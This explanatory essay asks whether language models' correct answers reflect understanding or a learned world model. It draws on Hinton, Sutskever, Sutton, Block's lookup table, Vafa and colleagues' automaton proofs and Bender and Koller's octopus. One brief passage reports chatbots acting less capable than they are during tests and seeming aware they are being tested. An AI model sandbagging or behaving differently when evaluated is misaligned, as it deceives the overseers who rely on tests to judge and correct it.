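# Do a language model's answers describe the world it has learned?

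## What a correct answer is said to show

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical units, trained to predict text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models. Their answers to questions are often right. Many people, including some of the researchers who developed the technology, conclude that the model understands the subject, meaning that it has learned how some part of the world is arranged and its answer describes what it has learned. Others think a program can give right answers without having learned any such thing. The disagreement matters in practice because a system that has learned how boiling depends on air pressure should cope with an unfamiliar case, while one that has only stored a sentence about boiling probably won't.

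Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whose research laid much of the groundwork for language models, argues that they understand the questions they answer. On the Big Technology podcast in 2026, he said sceptics have to believe that a system can correctly answer any question without understanding it, which he called absurd. "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question," he said, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*.

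He had argued along similar lines in 2023 to the journalist Joshua Rothman, whose New Yorker profile Chip Scanlan republished with annotations. The target then was the jibe that chatbots are "glorified autocomplete", a grander version of the phone feature that guesses your next word. Hinton accepted the label and disputed what people take from it. To be really good at predicting the next word, he said, a system has to understand what people are saying, and there is no other way to do it, so training a system to predict well forces it to understand. (Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar argument, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, rejects it.)

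Hinton had been impressed when he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke "Fox News is an oxy moron". Its first explanation was that Fox News is fake news. When Hinton pointed to the space before "moron", its next answer added that Fox News is addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Examples like this impress people, but they are hard to interpret, since ChatGPT explained the pun only after a hint.

### How often the answers are right

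Hinton's podcast argument depends on two claims, that chatbots answer a wide range of questions correctly and that doing so requires understanding. The first claim is much harder to dispute now than it was a few years ago.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to stay difficult. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover over a hundred subjects and have short answers that a grader can check. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. A later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 64.7% with tools, according to a web summary of Anthropic's tests that is also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

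The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 8% was low partly because the organisers tried each question on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models could answer. They logged over 70,000 attempts and kept about 13,000 questions for human review. A model could know a great deal and still do badly on questions chosen because models got them wrong. The model that scored 64.7% could search the web and run code. Without those tools it scored 56.8%, so they added about eight points and don't explain most of the rise. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently looked it up.

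Luck doesn't explain the recent score either. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, so blind guessing would earn at most about 5% of the marks. The early scores therefore suggest almost no ability, while the recent one suggests real ability.

It is unclear what ability is being measured, because the grader, itself a language model, only compares the final answer with the key and ignores the reasoning behind it. Phan and colleagues knew that a model could reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When this happened with a draft question, they encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices, so that the same reasoning would no longer work. Correct answers to hard questions are now common, but there is still disagreement about what they show.

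### Whether a right answer requires understanding

In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) drew on his own work to object to the New Yorker version of the argument. He wrote that when someone describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds him of a related one, and he offers what he remembers, which often helps. Occasionally he has to stop and reason through the problem, and that feels like a different activity. If a person can be useful for most of a meeting by association alone, then useful output doesn't require understanding.

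This is suggestive but not a clean counterexample, because Gelman has decades of experience in statistics and, as one commenter on the post pointed out, his associations draw on all the reasoning he did earlier. Another commenter objected to the logic of Hinton's argument. Hinton asserts that understanding is the only way to predict well, but gives no reason. Someone who assumes instead that ChatGPT does not understand can conclude from the same good predictions that understanding is not the only way. This doesn't refute Hinton, but it shows that the good predictions alone can't settle the question, because both sides accept them.

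Hinton's argument is strongest as a claim about a system's whole range of answers, because it relies on the word "any". A crib sheet can contain correct answers to ten questions, and nobody would credit the sheet with understanding. But no crib sheet covers every question a stranger might think of. The argument therefore gives much less reason to infer understanding from a single answer.

Much also depends on what "understand" means, and Hinton has a definition. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports a 2024 keynote in which he said that language models convert words into features, let the features interact, and use the result to predict the features of the next word, and "that is understanding". A feature here is a learned property that can be active or inactive. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with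 Yascha Mounk, Hinton described the meaning of "cat" as a large bundle of active features, including animate, hairy, and about the size of a breadbox. "Dog" is another bundle that overlaps heavily with it.

This account is informative about how the networks work, and it refutes the idea that they paste together stored passages. But as a definition of understanding, it is very easy to satisfy. A model that wrongly gives 100 °C as the boiling point on a high mountain has also converted words into features and let them interact. A right answer is therefore no better evidence of understanding in this sense than a wrong one, and such understanding does not show whether the model has learned how boiling works. Addressing that question requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

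### Where the answers come from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training it does this over an enormous body of writing and incurs a penalty for each token, usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows large as $p$ approaches 0. To write an answer, the system picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

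Training lowers the penalty by changing the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Hinton explained this to Mounk with a simplified example, a network that sorts pictures of birds from other pictures. The weights start out random, so the network's output for a bird is 50% bird. Increasing one weight slightly might move the output to 50.001%. If the change helps on average over a few hundred pictures, the trainer keeps it and goes on to the next weight. This would take practically forever with billions of weights, so real training calculates which way to change all of them at once. Nobody writes in the facts with either method. Robert Wright writes in an excerpt from *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) that nobody gives the model a dictionary, yet it ends up with a system for representing what words mean.

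Companies then train the model further, which researchers call fine-tuning. In one method, people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Another method uses tasks with checkable results, such as a sum with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests, and rewards the model when the result is right. The two methods can favor different answers, because raters reward what looks right to them, which may include a program that fails its tests.

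The weights are fixed after training, but the network's internal activity, the values its units take on as it processes a text, changes from one question to the next. If the model represents the air pressure at the place in question, that information should be in the activity. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a given fact off the activity. They might give the network several hundred descriptions of places at different heights, record the activity each time, and train the probe to output the air pressure. If the probe then gets the pressure right for new places, the activity carries that information.

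A network can contain information about a domain without using it. In this report, a world model is therefore an internal state that tracks how things are in some domain and that the system uses to produce its outputs. It need not look like a picture or a map, and it may be limited to one small part of physics.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model's answer describes the world it has learned" sounds like one claim. It can mean any of the following.

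- The accuracy claim: the answer is true.
- The world-model claim: the model produces the answer from a world model of the matter in question.
- The report claim: the answer states what the model's own world model contains, and not what one would expect a person to say.
- The reference claim: the model's words are about the things that people use those words for, so that "water" in its output is about water.

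A thermometer or a reference book can settle the accuracy claim, which is the only one an exam score measures directly. The other claims don't follow from it. A model can give a true answer from a stored sentence without having a world model of the matter. It can also have a good world model and still give a false answer, because it made an arithmetic error or produced what a mistaken person would have written.

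None of the four claims is about consciousness. Hinton thinks AI systems are already conscious, but he argues for that separately. According to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he points to chatbots that act less capable than they are during tests, and to researchers who describe a chatbot as "aware" that it was being tested, a word that implies consciousness in ordinary speech. Critics answer that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. Whoever is right, a system could track air pressure without feeling anything, and many conscious people don't know how altitude affects boiling.

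### Boiling water at 3,000 metres

Suppose someone asks a language model at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres, and it answers about 90 °C. The accuracy claim holds. Air pressure at that height is normally about 70 kilopascals (kPa), against 101 at sea level, and water boils at 90 °C under that pressure. The model could have arrived at the figure in several ways:

1. It stored a sentence that gives the boiling point at 3,000 metres.
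2. It learned a table of heights and boiling points, and interpolated between the entries.
3. It used the relation between pressure and boiling point.
4. It predicted what a person would say.

A system could answer that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres by recalling a stored sentence, using a table of heights, or taking account of air pressure. Follow-up questions can distinguish some of these methods. The stored sentence doesn't give the boiling point at 4,500 metres, which is about 85 °C, but the table does. If a storm lowers the air pressure at 3,000 metres by 3 kPa, the boiling point falls to about 89 °C. The table still gives 90 °C because the height hasn't changed, so a system has to take account of pressure to answer correctly.

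A pressure cooker makes the gap much wider. Let the cooker hold 100 kPa above the surrounding air at 3,000 metres, so that the total pressure inside is about 170 kPa. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a standard approximation in physics, gives the boiling point as

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{373.15} - \frac{R}{L}\,\ln\frac{P}{101.3}$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, $P$ the pressure in kPa, $R$ the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and $L$ the heat needed to vaporise a mole of water, about 40,700 joules. With $P = 70$ it gives about 90 °C, and with $P = 170$ about 115 °C.

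Wrong answers are informative here too. The same cooker at sea level would reach about 120 °C, so a model that outputs 120 °C may have retrieved the usual figure for pressure cookers and ignored the mountain. An answer of about 100 °C suggests that the model mistook 100 kPa for the total pressure in the cooker but applied the right relation between pressure and boiling point. That answer doesn't support the accuracy claim, but it is arguably better evidence for the world-model claim than a correct "90 °C" was.

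A right answer about the cooker isn't decisive either, since physics textbooks contain cooker problems and the model may have stored one. Changing the numbers helps to rule this out. For example, at 2,200 metres with 60 kPa of extra pressure, water boils at about 109 °C. There are half a million such questions, counting every whole metre of height up to 5,000 and every whole kilopascal of extra pressure up to 100. One short relation answers them all, while storing the answers would take a separate entry for each. So if a model gets a random sample right, storage alone is a poor explanation. This is Hinton's "any question" on a small scale, and the inference from answers to some grasp of the relation is fairly strong, though it covers only pressure and boiling.

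It is harder to rule out that the model is predicting what a person would say, because a physicist would also say 115 °C. One test is to keep the cooker and the mountain the same and change where the question seems to come from. If the output is 115 °C when the question reads like an engineering exam and 120 °C when it reads like a post on a cooking forum, the answer depends on the apparent source of the question as well as on the physics. If the output stays at 115 °C, the model may be reporting its own world model, or it may be predicting a physicist every time. No question about temperature can test the reference claim, because someone who denies that the word "water" in the output is about water can accept every figure above.

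## From good prediction to understanding

Hinton asserts that a system can't predict text well without understanding it. Ilya Sutskever, who worked in Hinton's laboratory as a student, offered a reason in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They recorded it the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

Text carries traces of events and of what people think about them. A newspaper prints "heavy rain closed the pass" because rain fell, the road closed, and a reporter thought it worth writing down. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". A shadow is also a projection, and its outline depends on the object that casts it even though it leaves out most of the detail. Sutskever grants that a network in training seems to learn only correlations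 between words, but he claims that capturing them really well takes some representation of the process that produced the text, and that more accurate prediction brings a more detailed representation. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that this process includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which a network could deduce from text.

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

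1. Events, and people's thoughts about them, determine much of what people write.
2. A network that represents those events and thoughts can predict text better than one that doesn't.
3. Above some level of accuracy, no other way of predicting text works.
4. Training takes networks above that level.
5. So trained networks represent the events and thoughts behind the text.

Hardly anyone disputes that events shape what people write, or that knowing about the events helps to predict it. The claim that there is no other way to predict it is more questionable, and it depends on the vague phrase "some level".

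### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the criminal, and the task is to predict the word after "the criminal's name is". Grammar narrows the options to names, and the earlier chapters narrow them to the characters, but to do better than that a reader has to work out who did it.

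Working out the culprit lowers the training penalty from the previous section, $-\log p$. Suppose there are eight suspects. A network that has picked up only their names gives each a probability of 1/8, and its penalty on the crucial word is about 2.1. A network that has followed the clues and gives the culprit a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1, so training favors it.

But a network can improve its predictions more easily by learning crime writers' habits. The obvious suspect in chapter two is usually innocent, and the culprit tends to be someone with a fair number of scenes and no apparent motive. A network that had learned these habits might give the culprit a probability of one half without tracking any alibis. Its penalty would be about 0.7, so it would already have most of the available gain. The remaining gain of 0.6 applies to one word in a book of perhaps 80,000, which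 comes to less than a hundred-thousandth per word. This adds up over a great many novels, but it is a weak push towards solving murders compared with the push towards skills such as correct grammar.

Another problem with the example is that the murder is fictional, so the writer's plan determined the name. A network that predicts the name has learned something about that plan, which is only as accurate about poisons and railway timetables as the writer was.

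Sutskever has better evidence in an experiment from 2017. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) recounts how his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Nobody had asked the network to tell happy reviews from angry ones, but it learned to do this very well because the two continue differently. Sutskever told Huang that a single unit in the network corresponded to the sentiment. He also pointed out that networks trained only on text can report that red is more similar to orange than to blue. In his account, information about how things look leaks into text slowly, and a network trained on trillions of words can pick it up.

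These cases support the argument, though they are easier than the novel. A reviewer's mood affects almost every sentence of the review, so tracking it throughout helps a network predict the text, but the murderer's identity openly affects the wording in only a few places. Training should therefore produce good representations of whatever shows up everywhere in text, and patchier ones of facts that rarely affect the next word.

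Sutskever also puts the argument in terms of compression. A predictor can shrink a file by storing each token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave that token. This is the training penalty in different units, so a network that predicts better can store the same text in less space. Sutskever's intuition is that very good compression must extract whatever regularities the data contain. The idea is attractive in the pressure cooker example, where one short relation replaces half a million stored boiling points. But a compressor can save a lot of space with rough rules and never find the relation.

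Scott Alexander thinks the common retort to all this, that a language model is merely a next-word predictor, confuses the model's training goal with how it works. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Likewise, a network trained to predict tokens need not work by consulting statistics about which token follows which, and Alexander expects that it contains something like a world model.

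This is a good answer to the retort, but it helps Sutskever less than it may seem to. If the training goal doesn't determine which mechanism a model uses, then neither does success at that goal, and Sutskever needs a separate argument to rule out the shallow mechanisms.

### Answers from a table

Philosophers were arguing about shallow mechanisms long before language models existed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes what is now called the Turing test if judges can't reliably identify it. Turing considered passing a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one, since a machine might think and still be bad at imitating a person.

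Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass the Turing test without thinking. Two people typing for an hour could produce only finitely many conversations, because they type at a limited speed with a limited set of characters. A huge team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible and stores them in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine does the same with the whole exchange so far. It can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

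Block gives a smaller example of the same thing. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Both opponents face brilliant play, even though Jones may be very bad at chess.

So right answers don't seem to logically entail understanding, even when they cover every question a judge could ask. This also applies to Hinton's "any question" version of the argument.

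The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ strings of 20 words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that handles questions nobody has asked before must therefore generalise, which means using the same stored material to answer many different questions.

The figure of $10^{80}$ exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about $10^{30}$ grammatical 20-word English sentences, and arbitrarily supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. A large data centre could store $10^{15}$ short answers, but a language model couldn't. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion weights, which at 16 bits each would provide about 0.03 bits per answer, when even a yes or no takes one bit. The problem is much worse for conversations.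 Block assumes that an hour-long conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the judge type up to 85 words per turn, mostly from a 10,000-word dictionary, and counted roughly $10^{367}$ possible messages for a single turn.

Block knew about the size problem and replied that it didn't matter, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), accepts this but argues that it barely weakens the test. If we assume only that the machine has to fit in the physical universe, passing is overwhelming statistical evidence that it isn't a table. *In support of behavioral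 tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises his later calculation that, given the physical limits on storing and sending information, a memorising machine could pass a test lasting a few seconds at most.

Shieber's standard is the relevant one for judging a real model's answer, because it doesn't matter that a table is conceivable if there is no chance that the model is one.

But ruling out a table doesn't establish a world model. Block also discusses a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, using about 200 lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program could respond to all $10^{80}$ strings, yet it represented nothing about fathers. Generalising is easy if the replies only have to sound appropriate. Block suggested that a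 small table plus a bag of such tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test. McDermott finds this fanciful, because nobody has produced a list of tricks that comes close, and producing one would itself be serious AI research.

Tricks aren't enough to answer the cooker questions, because a keyword can prompt a reply about cooking but can't supply the boiling point at an unfamiliar height and pressure. A system that keeps getting many questions right, each with a definite answer, has to use something that fits the structure of the subject. It could still be using a patchwork of partial rules that fails outside the range of the questions.

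McDermott also denies that the table would be unintelligent. Suppose a program works out its replies by modelling a mind, and a series of automatic rewriting steps turns it into an equivalent table. McDermott argues that the table is then an optimised version of the program, and that we should grant it whatever mental states we granted the original. We can use Block's example without settling this, because in both versions either programmers or a program worked out the replies beforehand. Nobody has written down the answers to most new questions put to a language model, so if its answers to them are reliably right, the model must be working them out.

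In John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese messages. The replies are excellent, but the person understands none of them. Block objected only to a trivial mechanism, whereas Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is never enough for understanding, however sophisticated the rules are. His argument therefore has little bearing on the world-model claim. The rule book could contain a detailed model of boiling, including pressures, and the person would understand the messages no better. The argument is more relevant to the reference claim, which concerns whether the symbols are about anything.

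### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

Sutskever says that predicting the next token "well enough" requires understanding what produced it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise version of this claim for simple worlds, and that version is true if "well enough" means perfectly.

Their worlds have a finite number of states, where a state is a complete description of the world at one moment. Each token is a move, and fixed rules determine which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to. Such a world is called a deterministic finite automaton. A door is about the simplest example. It has two states, open and shut, and two moves, "open" and "close", only one of which is legal in each state.

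Let $q$ be a state and $s$ any sequence of moves that leads to it. Write $L^W(q)$ for the set of all sequences that are legal from $q$ onwards, and $L^m(s)$ for the set of all sequences that the model $m$ could produce after reading $s$. The model *recovers* the world if

$$L^W(q) = L^m(s)$$

for every legal state $q$ and every $s$ that leads there. So the model must be able to produce every legal continuation, of any length, and no illegal one. *Exact next-token prediction* sounds like a weaker demand. It requires only that, after every such $s$, the model gives a probability above zero to a single next move $a$ if and only if $a$ is legal:

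$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff a \text{ is legal in } q.$$

Vafa and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. A legal sequence is a chain of legal moves, so a model that allows exactly the legal moves at every step allows exactly the legal sequences. Conversely, a model that gets all the legal sequences right also gets those of length one right, and these are the next moves.

This gives Sutskever's argument some support. Suppose two states of a world differ in what can happen later, but a network's internal activity is the same after reading text that leads to either one. Its predictions from then on would be the same in both cases, so it would eventually be wrong in one. A perfect predictor must therefore differ internally whenever the world differs in a way that affects what can happen later. In the door example, it has to keep track of whether the door is open.

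Still, "recovers" is a condition on what the model can output. An unlimited lookup table would also satisfy it by storing a separate entry for every history, even for the many histories that lead to the same state. And since no real model is perfect, it matters a lot what happens when a model is nearly perfect.

Vafa and colleagues show that nearly perfect prediction guarantees almost nothing about a model's understanding. Their example is a variant of Connect-4, a game in which players drop disks into the columns of an upright grid. In *cumulative Connect-4* nobody wins. The players keep dropping disks until the grid is full, and the only rule is that they can't choose a full column. The state is the number of disks in each column.

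Take seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far. It contains no information about the board. How often is its guess legal? Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, and 1,000 of those 1,001 possibilities leave room for another. The share of states in which all seven columns have room is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

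So in more than 99% of states every guess it could make is legal. A researcher who checked whether its next moves were legal would conclude that it had almost mastered the game.

In this example, accuracy is above 99% and fidelity is zero, which counts directly against the idea that the two rise together. The test doesn't reveal the problem because it checks only the next move. If one board has 990 disks in its first column and another has 400, every next move is legal on both, so no question about the next move can distinguish them. A sequence of eleven more disks in that column would fit on the second board but not on the first, and the uniform guesser allows all eleven on both. Vafa and colleagues base their own tests on longer sequences like this one, and they found a similar gap in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

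The game is an extreme case, because for almost all of it the state makes no difference to what may come next. In much ordinary writing the state matters sooner. If a character has left the room, the next line of dialogue probably isn't theirs. But in a lot of text, as on the half-empty board, the state has little effect on what comes next. A story can mention a kettle at 3,000 metres many times without a single word depending on the temperature of the water. A model could predict nearly all such stories well and still be unable to give the boiling point when asked. Average accuracy over a large body of text is therefore weak evidence of a world model, and accuracy on questions where the state makes a difference is much stronger evidence.

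### Predicting people and predicting events

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), has an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor of text. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models predict what a person would say. In his view, mimicking people, who have a model of the world, is not the same as having one.

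Patel replied that a system could hardly emulate trillions of tokens of text without building a world model. He also suggested that next-token prediction already has the features Sutton was asking for, since the network predicts a token, sees the actual one and adjusts. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, so it amounts to an action rather than the world's response to one. He added that a language model in use isn't surprised in any sense that matters, because an unexpected event doesn't change it.

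This objection combines two complaints. The one about surprise seems to me irrelevant, because it concerns whether a model keeps learning. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories and still know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Similarly, a model with fixed weights could have a world model that it never improves.

The complaint about what the model predicts is more serious. William Benzon raises a closely related one against Sutskever in New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024). Sutskever speaks of the "underlying reality" that led to a token, then moves on to people's thoughts and feelings as if these were the same thing. Benzon objects that the structure of people's minds differs from the structure of the world. Text passes through minds before it reaches the model, so a model trained on text can at best approximate how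 people think about the world. Sutskever's wording is closer to this in a second interview with Patel, also titled *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), where he described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text".

Until William Harvey published his work on circulation in 1628, European physicians generally followed Galen, who taught that the liver keeps making new blood and the body uses it up. A model trained only on medical books from before that date could predict every page perfectly and still represent blood as flowing one way. Making it better at predicting those books wouldn't correct the mistake, because its predictions would only match Galen's teaching more closely.

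But "all it can do" is too strong, because people's words depend on facts they may not understand. A climber who writes that the lentils were still hard after two hours at 4,000 metres has recorded something about boiling, without needing a theory of air pressure. People who keep ships' logs or tables of measurements write down what they observe with little change. When the next words of a text report what happened next, predicting what the person would say is nearly the same task as predicting what would happen.

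The same goes for experts. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. The professor thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer, a system has to reach the professor's conclusion, and if the question really is new, there is no existing answer to copy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system that can do this must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

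This works as long as the speaker is right. To predict people in general, and not just careful physicists, a model has to learn their mistakes as well as the physics. For the cooker at 3,000 metres, the best prediction of a cooking forum's answer may be 120 °C, even though the correct answer is 115 °C. So imitation can require a world model, but a given answer may come either from that world model or from the language model's picture of a mistaken speaker.

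In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever whether such a system could surpass the people it learned from. Sutskever suggested asking it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Such a person might not exist, he said, but a network that had learned from data about ordinary people how their characteristics affect what they do might be able to extrapolate. This is a conjecture about how well networks extrapolate, and it doesn't follow from the argument about prediction.

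### Training on results

Another reply to Sutton is that his description is out of date. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 only to predict text, but companies now also reward models for success on tasks with checkable results. In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that a network may take thousands of steps towards a solution, and the solution's score is then used as the training signal for every step. He added that companies reportedly now use more computing power for this kind of training than for predicting text.

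In *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, Downes (2026) reports that Garrin McGoldrick uses chess to explain the difference. One system predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another chooses the move most likely to win, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move. But in a position that grandmasters usually misjudge, the first system does better by repeating their mistake, and the second does better by avoiding it. McGoldrick thinks today's language models are more like the second system.

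This changes Sutskever's argument considerably. In 2023 he told Huang that the later stage of training taught the network no new knowledge and only communicated how people wanted it to behave. That stage then relied heavily on human ratings, which can make answers worse. According to The New Atlantis, GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam before such training and 77% after it. Rewards for correct solutions can teach a network things that no writer of its training text knew, and then its answers no longer depend only on what people would say.

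It is less clear how much understanding this produces. Sutskever said in the 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces a second, then brings back the first when told about the second. As one explanation, he suggested that companies design their training tasks with the well-known tests in mind. He compared the resulting model to a student who has practised competition problems for 10,000 hours and is not much good at anything else.

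Sutton also answered the point about results. When Patel mentioned that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, whose consequences a system has to learn from experience. The distinction depends on what the grader checks. A proof checker tests whether each step follows, and running a program shows what it does. For a question about boiling water on a mountain, the grader usually compares the answer with a key that a person wrote. Testing the answer directly would require someone to boil water on the mountain.

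## Whether words learned from text refer to things

Even if a model answers every question about the pressure cooker correctly, some philosophers and linguists would deny that the word "water" in its answers refers to water. The model learned from text in which "water" appears near "boil", "river" and "wet", but it had no contact with water itself. This objection concerns only the reference claim, so it is narrower than Searle's worry about understanding.

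### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define form as anything observable about a piece of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. It can be written as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ an intent, and understanding $e$ means working out $i$. Their argument goes roughly like this:

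1. Training text supplies only forms.
2. Meaning pairs forms with things that aren't forms.
3. The same forms are compatible with many different pairings.
4. So a learner that has only forms can't find out which pairing is right, however clever it is and however much text it has.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which knows no English and can't visit the islands, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends B the instructions, the octopus can praise the idea but can't try it out. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. Bender and Koller predict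 that the octopus won't be able to help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

The story includes a prediction that a system with no access to things will eventually reveal that lack by answering badly. It also includes the principle that nothing in the signals determines what they are about.

Later models count against the prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often reply plausibly to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller also expected that a model trained on text alone couldn't learn arithmetic, but *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) notes that networks have since learned to add integers. A defender could reply that the octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read a great deal of advice about bears. That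 is fair, but the defender then concedes that enough text can produce good answers about bears without any contact with them.

None of this refutes the principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. The octopus's replies then make sense in every situation, but it is still hard to say what would make its word "coconut" refer to coconuts. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) describes language models as "far more grounded than critics expected" because they can write convincingly about getting your feet wet. That ability bears on the prediction about how well the octopus could reply, not on whether its words refer to things.

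### Three towns on a road

The principle is easiest to see in a small case. A road runs from west to east through three towns, each 10 km from the next. Someone who has never been there has a bundle of letters containing only these facts:

- Ashby is 10 km from Milton.
- Colby is 10 km from Milton.
- Ashby is 20 km from Colby.

There are six ways to match the three names with the three towns. Four put Milton at one end of the road, 20 km from one of the other towns, so the letters rule them out. The other two put Milton in the middle, with Ashby to its west or its east.

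The letters can't decide between these two. If $T$ is the set of facts and $\sigma$ swaps the names "Ashby" and "Colby" wherever they occur, then

$$\sigma(T) = T,$$

so whatever makes the facts true under one matching also makes them true under the other. More letters won't help if they have the same symmetry. A reader could learn every relation in them and still not know which end of the road is Ashby.

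If the letters also say that Ashby has a harbour, and only the eastern town has one, the symmetry is gone, because swapping the names gives "Colby has a harbour", which isn't in the letters. Anyone who knows what a harbour is can then work out that Ashby is the eastern town.

But a learner with nothing except the letters also has to work out what "harbour" means. If the western town has the only windmill, "harbour" might mean windmill, and Ashby might be the western town after all. More text would help, such as a statement that ships unload at harbours, but then the learner has to work out what "ships" means. It isn't obvious whether adding text would ever leave only one way to match the words to things.

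Some of Bender and Koller's critics think words learned from text do refer to things. The world is asymmetrical in many ways, and words tend to occur together when the things they stand for do. These patterns are similar across languages. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) notes that programs can match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary, using only the relations between words within each language. If the structure of English is distinctive enough to match its words with French ones, it may also be distinctive enough to match them with things in the world.

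The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for proposals like this in 1928. He pointed out, against Bertrand Russell, that a structure fits any collection with enough members if any relation may count. Three spoons in a drawer fit the letters if "is 10 km from" can stand for whatever relation between spoons makes the sentences true. The proposal therefore has to limit which relations count, for example to physical distance or to how similar things look to people. Whether only one matching then fits is an empirical question.

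Guerzhoy suggests also narrowing the options by preferring the simplest theory that explains the signals. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could observe the planets but not touch them. They too had several theories that fitted the data, and preferring simple ones helped them choose.

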